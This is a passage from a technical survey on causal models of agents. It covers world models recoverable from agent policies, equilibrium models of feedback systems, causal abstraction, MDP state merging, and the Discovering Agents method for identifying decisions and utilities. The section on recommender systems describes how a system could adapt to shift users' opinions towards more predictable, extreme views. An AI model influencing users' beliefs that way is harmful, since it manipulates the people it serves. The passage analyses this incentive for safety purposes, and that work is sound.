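| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. Most of the remaining error at depth 600 probably comes from the agents' own learning. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each state-action pair about 100 times, and with 100 trials, an estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

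These agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model already known to exist, using only the agent's choices. It doesn't test the procedure on an agent trained without an explicit model, where finding one would be more surprising.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result fails for agents that pursue only goals for the next turn. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target states, but not how likely. Any optimal policy for these goals is also optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and in such an environment a given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1. The policy still reveals how some actions compare. If the agent restarts the boiler when asked to have it lit on the next turn, restarting is at least as likely to achieve this as holding.

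Both theorems require a scale to compare the unknown probability with. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the experimenter provides this scale by choosing $q$. In the second theorem, the repeated attempts provide it, and single-turn goals provide no equivalent.

### Random choices and hidden states

A deterministic agent has to choose one of the two bets, so its choices reveal something even at a failure rate of 0.9. An agent that may randomise can instead toss a coin between the boiler bets, and it then wins exactly half the time whatever $k$ and the true probability are. Since no agent can win more than 100% of the time, its failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, yet its choices contain no information about the boiler.

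Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that recovery is possible for any failure rate below one half. The procedure looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent's preferred first action changes. With $m$ attempts, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

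For the old boiler with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, this is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also weakens the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal of a given depth. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with the depth. The agent need only be competent at goals with at most two alternatives, and the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$. The number of these goals grows only exponentially, but there are still far too many to test one by one.

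Partial observation causes a different problem, because the agent may never be in the same situation twice. Cifuentes extends the theorem to this case too. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment restarts from time to time, so they can recreate a history and question the agent again. They recover a model of how observations follow from actions. The resets need not be exact, since accepting situations in which the agent's belief is close to the original adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

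Such a model still doesn't identify the hidden mechanism. If one agent modelled the boiler in the locked cellar and another modelled the counter that imitates it, no one could tell them apart by giving them goals about thermometer readings.

### A causal graph or a table of transitions

The first theorem recovers more than the second. Transition probabilities may not determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other, as with the braking car and its brake light. An agent could achieve every possible goal without knowing this, because it can plan with the probability that both occur together. But if the bulb breaks, an agent that believes the light causes the braking would expect the car not to slow down. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

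Neither theorem recovers counterfactuals, which probabilities of this kind leave open.

### Whether the agent has the model

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the first theorem but objects to the term "world model". The post argues that an agent has a world model only if its internal structure includes a part that represents the world and that the rest of the agent consults. The theorem is only about behaviour. Similarly, one can compute a utility function from the choices of anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, but it doesn't follow that the person stores this function and maximises it.

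The objection applies to the ice-cream seller, who might follow a book, written by somebody else, that lists the right decision for every mixture of interventions. We could compute the effect of the weather on the crowd from the seller's decisions, even though the seller never thinks about either.

*General agents contain world models* accepts much of this. It claims that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and it makes no claim about what the agent knows. It also distinguishes its theorems from those about utility, which can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Its own theorems recover the environment's true probabilities. The same procedure works for every environment of the permitted kind, so the information must come from the agent, whereas in the seller's case it comes from the author of the book.

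The policy arguably contains a model in the sense that a tide table contains information about the moon. The conference title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easier to misread, because "need" suggests that the agent consults the model when it acts. The paper's claim that there is no "model-free path" to general agents can also be misread. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes a training method that doesn't build an explicit model. The theorem doesn't rule out such training, but it implies that one can compute a model from the policy of any sufficiently general agent that the training produces.

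Neither theorem provides evidence about an agent's internal structure, which one has to examine to find out whether the agent uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite such evidence from a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

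The Alignment Forum post also objects that the agent in the first theorem learns about interventions directly, as if it could sense them from outside the world. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one. An agent that didn't need to be told about the change could ignore the message, and the theorem would still apply to it. The reply is logically correct, but often no agent could cope without the message. The ice-cream seller decides before seeing the weather or the crowd, so without a message the seller would have to make the same decision in every environment and would sometimes be wrong.

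The second theorem depends mostly on the agent's first action. The agent must bet on the boiler before trying a single restart, so it can do well only if its policy already reflects the odds. This is a reasonable requirement where a first mistake could be fatal. But many agents learn as they go, and one that could test the boiler a few times before committing might achieve most ordinary goals without any prior information about the boiler. The theorem does not apply to such an agent until it has learned enough to bet well.

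## Dynamical systems, feedback and coarse-grained causal models

In the interaction loop, the agent and the environment take turns. A heater and a room don't, because each affects the other all the time. To describe this, one gives the environment a state $x$ and the agent a state $u$, with a differential equation for each:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, m(u)), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = g(u, s(x))$$

Here $s(x)$ is what the agent's sensors register and $m(u)$ is what its motors do, so they correspond to the observation and the action. The two equations form one larger dynamical system. They do not identify either half as the agent, or $u$ as a belief.

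Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and the room is at $T$ degrees. The heater's output $H$ is the number of degrees above the outside temperature at which it could hold the room. A controller adjusts $H$ according to how far the room is below 22 degrees. With time in minutes,

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.1\,(10 + H - T), \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = 0.5\,\bigl(2(22 - T) - H\bigr)$$

The first equation is the environment and the second is the agent. Each contains the other's variable, so the causal graph has a cycle.

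Unrolling the system in time removes the cycle, as it did for the on-off thermostat. In steps of one minute,

$$T_{t+1} = 0.9\,T_t + 0.1\,H_t + 1, \qquad H_{t+1} = 0.5\,H_t - T_t + 22$$

If the room starts at 10 degrees with the heater off, it is still at 10 after one minute, with $H = 12$, and reaches 11.2 after two, with $H = 18$. An intervention on this model can last for a minute or for a week. But modeling a single day takes 2,880 variables, and the time steps must be shorter than the time the feedback takes. With hourly readings, the room and heater have already adjusted to each other by each reading, so the model has a cycle again.

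The other route accepts this and models only the values at which the system settles, which here are 18 degrees and $H = 8$.

### From differential equations to structural equations

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, work out when such settled values form an SCM. They start with interventions that hold a variable at a constant value forever. Such an intervention acts like an extra force that pushes the variable back whenever it moves away from that value. As the force grows without limit, it overrides the variable's own equation.

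At equilibrium all rates of change are zero, which leaves one equation for each variable:

$$(T)\;\; 0 = 10 + H - T, \qquad (H)\;\; 0 = 2(22 - T) - H$$

The labels are needed because setting the left side of a differential equation to zero removes the information about which variable the equation governs. If someone unplugs the heater, $H = 0$ has to replace the equation labelled $H$, and the room settles at 10 degrees. If it replaced the other equation, we would wrongly conclude that unplugging the heater warms the room to 22 degrees.

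The last step is to solve each equation for the variable in its label:

$$T = 10 + H, \qquad H = 2(22 - T)$$

This is an SCM with a cycle. Holding the heater at $H = 10$ brings the room to 20 degrees, and holding the room at 20 degrees by some other means makes the controller set $H = 4$. Replacing the controller with one that reacts twice as strongly is a soft intervention on the second equation, and the room then settles at 19.6 degrees.

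Mooij and colleagues prove that intervening on the differential equations and letting the system settle gives the same result as deriving the SCM first and intervening on that. The theorem has two main conditions. The system must settle to the same state from every starting state, both with and without the intervention. Each variable must also settle when the variables it depends on are held fixed, since otherwise its equation has no unique solution.

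The SCM no longer contains the rates 0.1 and 0.5, so a room that settles in minutes and one that takes weeks have the same model. Causal models of trained agents often leave out the learning dynamics in the same way and represent only the policy that learning converged to.

The paper's own example is a row of masses between two walls, joined by springs and slowed by friction. Suppose a mass has its left neighbour at position $a$ and its right neighbour at position $b$. If the springs to them have stiffness $k$ and $k'$ and natural lengths $l$ and $l'$, the mass comes to rest at

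$$x = \frac{k\,(a + l) + k'\,(b - l')}{k + k'}$$

(The printed formula mistakenly has a different spring's stiffness in the denominator.) Neighbouring masses affect each other, so all the causal links run both ways.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, connect the two routes. For linear systems, they start from the unrolled model, which has no cycles, and prove that its long-run limit is an SCM that may have them. For the room, their formula gives the same two structural equations. A cycle can therefore summarise many small steps forward in time, and need not mean that two things cause each other instantaneously. The theorem requires each step to bring different trajectories closer together, in suitable units. It also requires the noise to stay constant during a run, so the weather may change from day to day but not while the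 room is settling.

### Systems that settle in many places, or nowhere

Some systems settle at a point that depends on where they started. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, give the example of an enzyme that binds to a substrate to form a complex, which splits into the enzyme and a product. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product drains away, but the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, stays at its starting value. With the reaction rates from their simulation, the substrate settles at a concentration of 0.8 if the total enzyme is 1, and at 0.31 if it is 2.

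They prove that no SCM over the four concentrations can represent this. If an experimenter holds three of the concentrations fixed, the value at which the fourth settles determines its structural equation. None of these four equations contains the starting amounts, and the equations for the free enzyme and the complex are the same relation solved for different variables. The SCM therefore has many solutions and does not determine which one will occur.

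Their alternative is a *causal constraints model*, which pairs each equation with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, the conservation law for the enzyme holds unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex. Adding this law selects the right solution.

Blom and colleagues prove that such a model exists for every dynamical system with unique trajectories. The result is limited because the model in the proof has a separate constraint for every set of variables that someone might fix, so it only lists the outcome of each intervention. A more compact model requires knowing the system's conserved quantities, which can be hard to find. Whether an SCM fails also depends on the choice of variables. If nobody can intervene on the complex, an ordinary SCM over the other three concentrations is enough.

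Other systems never settle, such as the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey (wolves and rabbits, for example), in which the two populations rise and fall forever. Setting the rates of change to zero gives a pair of constant populations, which the system reaches only if it starts there. The later causal constraints model correctly has no solution, because a conserved quantity contradicts its other equations. If someone holds the number of wolves constant at too low a level, the rabbits multiply without limit. The causal constraints model handles this case correctly, whereas Mooij and colleagues state that the rabbits die out for almost any constant number of wolves.

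An equilibrium model can at best show that such a system has no equilibrium. Predicting how many rabbits there will be next spring, or when an on-off thermostat will next switch, requires the differential equations or the unrolled model.

### Several ways to set one variable

Many real controllers keep increasing the heat while the room is too cold, for example with $dH/dt = 20 - T$. The room then settles at exactly 20 degrees. But the controller's equilibrium equation is $T = 20$, which doesn't contain $H$, so one cannot solve it for $H$ and the construction of the SCM fails.

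The expression $do(T=18)$ does not distinguish between two ways of setting the temperature to 18. Someone could turn the dial, which replaces the controller's equation with $T = 18$, and the heater settles at $H = 8$. Or they could hold the air at 18 degrees with a powerful air conditioner, which replaces the room's equation. The controller's target is still 20, so it raises the heat forever.

*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) studies this problem using a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. At equilibrium, three laws hold: outflow equals inflow, outflow is proportional to the drain's area and to the square root of the pressure, and pressure is proportional to depth. Suppose the inflow is 6, the drain's area is 2 and the strength of gravity is 1, in arbitrary units. The table shows three ways of setting the depth to 4.

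| Intervention | Law replaced | Depth | Pressure | Outflow through drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| cut the tub down so that it overflows | outflow equals inflow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| disable the drain and divert the inflow to the outlet | outflow depends on pressure | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| seal the tub at this height and fill it completely | pressure depends on depth | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Mooij addresses this by specifying which equation an intervention replaces as well as which variable it sets. His graphs have separate nodes for variables and equations. An algorithm works out which equation determines which variable, and the result can change. In the ordinary tub, the inflow determines the outflow, the outflow determines the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. In the overflowing tub, the order is reversed. An SCM cannot represent this change because it permanently ties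 each equation to one variable. But the new graphs still describe only equilibria, and they don't show whether the system reaches one.

### When a coarser model is faithful

An equilibrium model is one kind of coarse model, and a model of totals or averages is another. Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test for whether a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. It uses a function $\tau$ from detailed states to coarse states and a function $\omega$ from detailed interventions to coarse ones. For every intervention $i$ on an agreed list,

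$$\tau\bigl(P_L^{do(i)}\bigr) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))}$$

where $P_L$ and $P_H$ are the probability distributions of the detailed and the coarse model. Intervening and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening and then intervening. For the room, $\tau$ takes a whole trajectory to its limit, and $\omega$ takes "hold the heater at 10 in every minute" to $do(H=10)$. The list cannot include switching the heater on and off forever, because the room then has no limit.

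Two further conditions apply to $\omega$. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention. If one detailed intervention extends another by fixing more variables, the coarse version of the first must extend or equal the coarse version of the second.

Total cholesterol fails the test. It is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues take LDL to raise the risk of heart disease and HDL to lower it. Researchers once assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, and the studies reached opposite conclusions about its effect. To see how this can happen, suppose the risk in percent is

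$$R = 10 + 4\,\text{LDL} - 2\,\text{HDL}$$

A patient with an LDL of 3 and an HDL of 1.5 has a total of 4.5 and a risk of 19%. One diet raises the total to 5.5 by raising LDL, and the risk goes up to 23%. Another raises it to 5.5 by raising HDL, and the risk falls to 17%. Both are ways of setting the total to 5.5, so no coarse model with only the total and the risk can be right about both. (Trials of several drugs that raise HDL found no fall in heart attacks, but the example works as long as the two types have different effects.)

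In the bathtub, the ambiguity arises even though the model includes all relevant variables, and naming the equation resolves it. Here it arises because the coarse model merges LDL and HDL. One remedy is to keep them separate. Another is to allow only diets that raise LDL and leave HDL unchanged. A third is to merge them differently, for example as $2\,\text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$, which completely determines the risk in this formula and so would be a valid coarse variable. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages work as coarse variables in a linear model if each detailed cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL violate this condition.

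The test can also be too easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, point out that if the list contains no real interventions and the noise has only one possible value, any two models pass, however unrelated they are. They add requirements in stages:

- The test must be passable for every probability distribution over the detailed model's noise.
- $\tau$ must determine $\omega$. A detailed intervention has a coarse counterpart only if the states it leaves possible map onto exactly the states that the coarse intervention leaves possible. Fixing LDL alone has no counterpart, since the total can still vary, but fixing both LDL and HDL does.
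- In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention on the coarse variables must have a detailed counterpart.
- In a *constructive* abstraction, each coarse variable must also summarise its own separate cluster of detailed variables.

They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive. Whether these examples refute the conjecture depends on what counts as a minor condition.

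Beckers and Halpern prove that the first requirement is equivalent to the existence of a map from detailed noise to coarse noise under which the two routes give the same result for each setting of the noise, not just on average. Two interventions on the same detailed run then correspond to two interventions on the same coarse run, so counterfactuals about the listed interventions carry over. The original test does not guarantee this. Armstrong's two environments, in which both actions have the same effects, pass it in both directions with nothing renamed, but they differ in what the action not taken would have done.

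Most coarse models are only approximately right. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the mismatch between the two routes the *abstraction error*. A coarse model that predicts a 20% risk at a total cholesterol of 5.5 is three percentage points off for either diet. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) adapt the test to decide when one can model a group of agents as a single agent.

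### Merging the states of a decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own ways of simplifying a model, which focus on rewards and the effects of actions. A *bisimulation* sorts the states of an MDP into groups. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group, every action $a$ and every group $G$, it requires

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

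Suppose a cellar has two boilers, A and B, which the agent can fully observe, and a lamp that somebody switches on and off at random. The agent can hold or restart either boiler, and a restart leaves that boiler lit with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 when at least one boiler is lit. There are eight states, and bisimulation reduces them to four by ignoring the lamp.

It cannot merge "only A lit" with "only B lit", because restarting A might put out the only lit boiler in one case and can do no harm in the other. An *MDP homomorphism* allows this by also renaming the actions, in a way that may depend on the state. It consists of a map $f$ on states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ on actions, such that

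$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a), \qquad P'(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s'' \mid s, a)$$

where $P'$ and $R'$ belong to the smaller MDP. With the actions "restart a lit boiler" and "restart an unlit boiler", only the number of lit boilers matters, which leaves three states. With either method, the best policy for the smaller MDP translates back into a best policy for the original, and the two have the same value.

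A bisimulation also passes Rubenstein and colleagues' test if the list contains only interventions on actions. For any fixed sequence of actions, the groups have the same probabilities whether one intervenes before or after grouping the states. A homomorphism may fail even this restricted test. If one boiler is lit but we don't know which, the fixed order "restart A" amounts to a random choice between the two coarse actions, which no hard intervention on the coarse action can reproduce. The homomorphism still preserves the values of policies that can observe the boilers before acting.

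Neither method guarantees anything about interventions on the state or on its mechanisms. Suppose a mechanic changes boiler A so that restarts never light it. It now matters which boiler is lit, and a model that only counts lit boilers cannot represent the change. A causal abstraction whose list of interventions included this one would have to distinguish between the boilers.

Causal abstraction does not guarantee that the coarse model is useful for choosing actions. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving out a variable with no effects always passes their test. In an MDP where the agent doesn't observe its reward, the reward has no effects, so a causally faithful model can omit it.

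Small differences also prevent exact merging. If restarts worked 50% of the time for A and 51% for B, the boilers would no longer be symmetric. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) therefore merges states that need only be similar in some respect. In its example, an electric taxi has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The MDP has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid.

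The method first picks a set of states, such as those with a low risk of an empty battery. It then looks for *causes*, the smallest combinations of facts that guarantee a state is in this set. One cause is that the taxi is at the charging station and its battery isn't empty. States that satisfy the same causes form a group.

The states in a group can respond differently to the same action, so the model needs a rule for combining their transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a breakdown with probability 0.1 from one state and never from another. The average is 0.05, which is too high if the taxi only visits the safe state. One alternative is to keep the interval from 0 to 0.1. Another is to treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the original state from the group. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the value computed from averages can be too high or too low, while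 the true value always lies between the best and worst cases given by the interval and game versions. The game version did best in their experiments.

These abstractions are causal in a different sense from Rubenstein and colleagues'. A cause here is a sufficient condition for belonging to a set of states, and the method doesn't test the effects of intervening on the battery or the traffic. The bounds on the value hold for any grouping, whether or not it comes from causes. Finding the causes requires solving the full MDP first, so the method saves no work on that model. The practical gain would come from finding causes in a small model and using them to simplify a larger one, and Schmidt and colleagues report that this often works.

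## Identifying agents inside a causal model

A plain SCM cannot represent a goal, so modellers traditionally label some variables as decisions and others as goals by hand.

### Influence diagrams and causal games

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. Chance variables have functions, as in an SCM. The agent chooses the function for each decision variable, so the model doesn't specify one. An arrow into a decision variable shows what the agent knows when it decides. Utility variables are numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise.

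*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as an influence diagram. Suppose the agent can see the boiler and acts twice.

| Variable | Meaning | Type | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | boiler lit or unlit at the start | chance | – |
| $D_1$ | restart or hold | decision | $S_1$ |
| $S_2$ | boiler after the first action | chance | $S_1$, $D_1$ |
| $U_2$ | 1 if lit, otherwise 0 | utility | $S_2$ |
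| $D_2$ | restart or hold | decision | $S_2$ |
| $S_3$ | boiler after the second action | chance | $S_2$, $D_2$ |
| $U_3$ | 1 if lit, otherwise 0 | utility | $S_3$ |

(The full definition also has a reward for $S_1$, which no decision can affect, and a decision after $S_3$, which affects nothing.) Choosing a function for each decision turns the diagram into an SCM. If the boiler starts unlit, the rule "restart when unlit, otherwise hold" earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 on average, the best possible.

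A *causal game* can have several agents, and its *game graph* shows which decisions and utilities belong to each. One agent's best decision rule can depend on the other agents' rules, so the usual prediction is an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule.

The effect of an intervention in a causal game depends on whether it comes before or after the agents choose their rules. Suppose a mechanic rewires the boiler so that "hold" restarts it and "restart" does nothing. An agent that knows this in advance swaps the two actions and still earns 1.25. If the mechanic rewires the boiler after the agent has chosen its rule, the agent keeps pressing "restart" on an unlit boiler and earns nothing. An ordinary SCM represents only the second case, because an intervention in an SCM leaves every other function unchanged.

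The labels themselves come from the modeller, and the formalism would accept a rock as a decision-maker.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* replaces the hand-made labels with a test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

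A *mechanised causal model* expresses this by adding, for each ordinary variable $V$, a *mechanism variable* $\tilde V$ that represents the function that sets $V$. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first function changes the second. Arrows among ordinary variables cannot form a loop, but arrows among mechanism variables can, because two agents can adapt to each other.

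Researchers in causality usually assume no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in every country, however mountainous. *Discovering Agents* points out that this assumption fails whenever an agent is involved, because a decision rule depends on the mechanisms that determine what the decision achieves. Methods that assume independent mechanisms may therefore give wrong results on sociological data, or on data from a reinforcement learning agent in training.

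### The mouse on the ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise the mouse slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

Going right succeeds with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. In general, the advantage of going right is

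$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

so right is better when $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of one half.

| $p$ | $q$ | Success going right | Success going left | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

Lowering $p$ to 0.25 makes the mouse switch to the left, which reveals an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. Moving the cheese reveals an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. But making the ice only a little worse reveals nothing, and neither does changing both numbers at once. An experimenter therefore has to try many settings before concluding that an arrow is absent.

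The two arrows don't yet show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right. *Discovering Agents* separates the two with *terminal* arrows. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects anything else.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects anything else.

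Suppose the experimenter feeds the mouse with the same probability wherever it ends up, and the mouse knows this. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ is not terminal and the position matters only as a means to food. The arrow from $\tilde U$ meets both conditions, because $U$ affects no other variable, and because the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was if the ice carried it to a random square whatever it chose. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is its utility and $X$ is a chance variable.

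The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about. One way to let it learn about a change is to repeat the trial many times. A change to a mechanism then lasts through all the trials, and the experimenter records the new decision rule once the mouse has stopped learning. An intervention on an ordinary variable happens in a single trial after that, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* derives the arrows between mechanisms from this kind of repetition. For example, a program might choose between slot machines over two rounds. The payout odds affect the first reward, which affects the program's rule for the second round. If the model omits the first round's choice and reward, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the rule. The appendix then merges the two rounds' odds into one variable and their rules into another. The arrow summarises a learning process, much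 as the cyclic equations for the heated room summarise many small steps in time.

Adapting to a mechanism is also different from observing a variable. Suppose a caretaker always does the opposite of what the boiler's controller outputs. A controller that learns this will output the opposite of the action that serves its goal, although it never observes what the caretaker does on a given turn. *Discovering Agents* criticises an earlier diagram of overridden actions for drawing such a dependence as if the agent had observed the override.

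### Three algorithms and their assumptions

*Discovering Agents* turns the test into algorithms. One of them, *Mechanised Causal Graph Discovery*, takes each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, and holds all the others fixed by intervention. It varies the first variable and draws an arrow to the second if the second's distribution changes. It then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

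*Agency Identification* converts the result into a game graph. For every terminal arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other variables.

*Mechanism Identification* goes the other way. Starting from a game graph, it draws an arrow from $\tilde V$ to $\tilde D$ if the best rule for $D$ could depend on the function for $V$, given what the agent observes. A graphical test by the game theorists Koller and Milch decides this. The arrow is terminal if $V$ is one of the agent's utilities and some path leads from $D$ to $V$ without passing through another of them. (The printed pseudocode omits the condition that $V$ is a utility, although the proofs rely on it. Followed literally, it would make the mouse's position a goal.)

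The correctness proof needs five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one of each. Two variables count as connected if the decision affects the utility by a path that avoids the agent's other utilities.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally in every situation.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
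- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic function.

Under these assumptions, experiments followed by Agency Identification recover the true game graph. This guarantee applies to systems that already consist of perfectly rational agents. For systems that adapt only partly, the guarantee is weaker. The procedure still finds a decision if the model includes its utility, or a variable between the two, and if someone can make a relevant change that the agent responds to. But it may also label variables as decisions when they are not.

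The second assumption resembles the zero-regret condition under which Richens and Everitt recover a causal graph from an agent's policies. In many environments, an agent that behaves well enough for the procedure to be reliable must also have a policy that encodes how its environment works.

### What the translation to a game graph loses

Two further theorems concern translation between game graphs and mechanised graphs without experiments. Converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back recovers the original. Starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip recovers the original only if the graph comes from a game that satisfies the assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has a terminal one. Otherwise, arrows into the mechanisms of chance or utility variables would be lost, because a game graph cannot represent them.

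A recommender system illustrates why such an arrow can matter. The system shows a user content ($D$), which changes the user's opinion from $H_1$ to $H_2$. Some researchers worry that such systems push people towards extreme opinions because these make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinion. The game graph then has no path from $H_2$ to the utility, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence the user's opinion.

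But engineers commonly fit the click predictor to data about past users, whose opinions had also changed in response to recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the predictor and the recommender's policy would also be different. The mechanised graph therefore contains the path $\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$, so the system adapts to how it influences people. The game graph lacks the arrow into $\tilde U$. If engineers built the predictor differently, this arrow might not exist and the system might be as safe as intended. *Discovering Agents* concludes that one can trust incentives inferred from a game graph only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of its non-decision variables.

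### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts that learn together. A *critic* gives each possible action a score $Q$, its estimate of the expected reward. An *actor* chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$ and through it the reward $R$. The actor's utility is $Y = Q(A)$, the critic's score for the chosen action. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, so it does best when its scores are accurate.

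In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a puzzle about actor-critic systems. An actor and a critic are trained together to get a system that steers towards high reward. But it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as a chance variable. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so by the standard analysis the system is not trying to influence them.

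The procedure in *Discovering Agents* identifies two agents in an actor-critic system, the actor and the critic. Suppose one action yields a reward of 3 and another yields 1, and experimenters swap the actions' effects. The critic learns new scores, and the actor then changes its choice. If the experimenters hold the critic's rule fixed during the swap, the actor's choice stays the same. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from $\tilde S$ (how actions produce their effects) to $\tilde Q$ (the critic's rule) but none from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$ (the actor's rule). The actor pursues a high score from the critic, the critic pursues accurate scores, and neither alone pursues the reward.

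The corrected graph prevents the false conclusion, since an analysis designed for one agent does not apply to two, but it doesn't explain where the system's pursuit of reward comes from. A coarser graph with only the action, the state and the reward shows a single agent with an incentive to influence the state and the reward. Later work on collective agency examines when it is legitimate to treat several agents as one.

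### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

Agency Identification treats two agents with the same utility as one. In an *assistance game*, a human knows what they want, and a robot shares the human's utility but has to infer it from what the human does. Terminal arrows connect the shared utility to the decisions of both, so the algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The mechanised graph is still correct, and only the grouping is wrong. *Discovering Agents* suggests that a condition on what each agent remembers might separate the two, but leaves this to future work.

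The procedure also misses an agent whose decision does not affect its own utility. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to work hard, and pupils want good marks. By the time the teacher marks an essay, the pupil has already done the work, so the mark cannot affect what the teacher cares about. The teacher's marking rule can still affect how hard pupils work, because they know the rule and adapt to it. But the procedure holds the pupils' rule fixed while it tests the teacher's, so it detects no incentive for the teacher to adapt and labels the mark a chance variable. This gap is serious because threats, promises and deterrence all work through rules that other agents know about. The assumption about optimal play rules out agents that influence others in this way, and *Discovering Agents* leaves open which learning systems would come to do so.

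### Thermostats and frozen policies

*Discovering Agents* treats most trained policies like the thermostat, which passes the adaptation test only if its designers are counted as part of the system. If someone trains a policy to run the boiler and then freezes it, swapping the two buttons will not change the policy, although retraining it after the swap would. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally isn't.

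By the same reasoning, a knee-jerk reflex is an agent only together with the evolution that produced it. This seems to explain reasonably well where simple systems get their purpose, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what they do afterwards. A frozen policy can still pursue its old goal very effectively in the world it was trained for, so identifying the training process as the agent doesn't show that the policy is safe.

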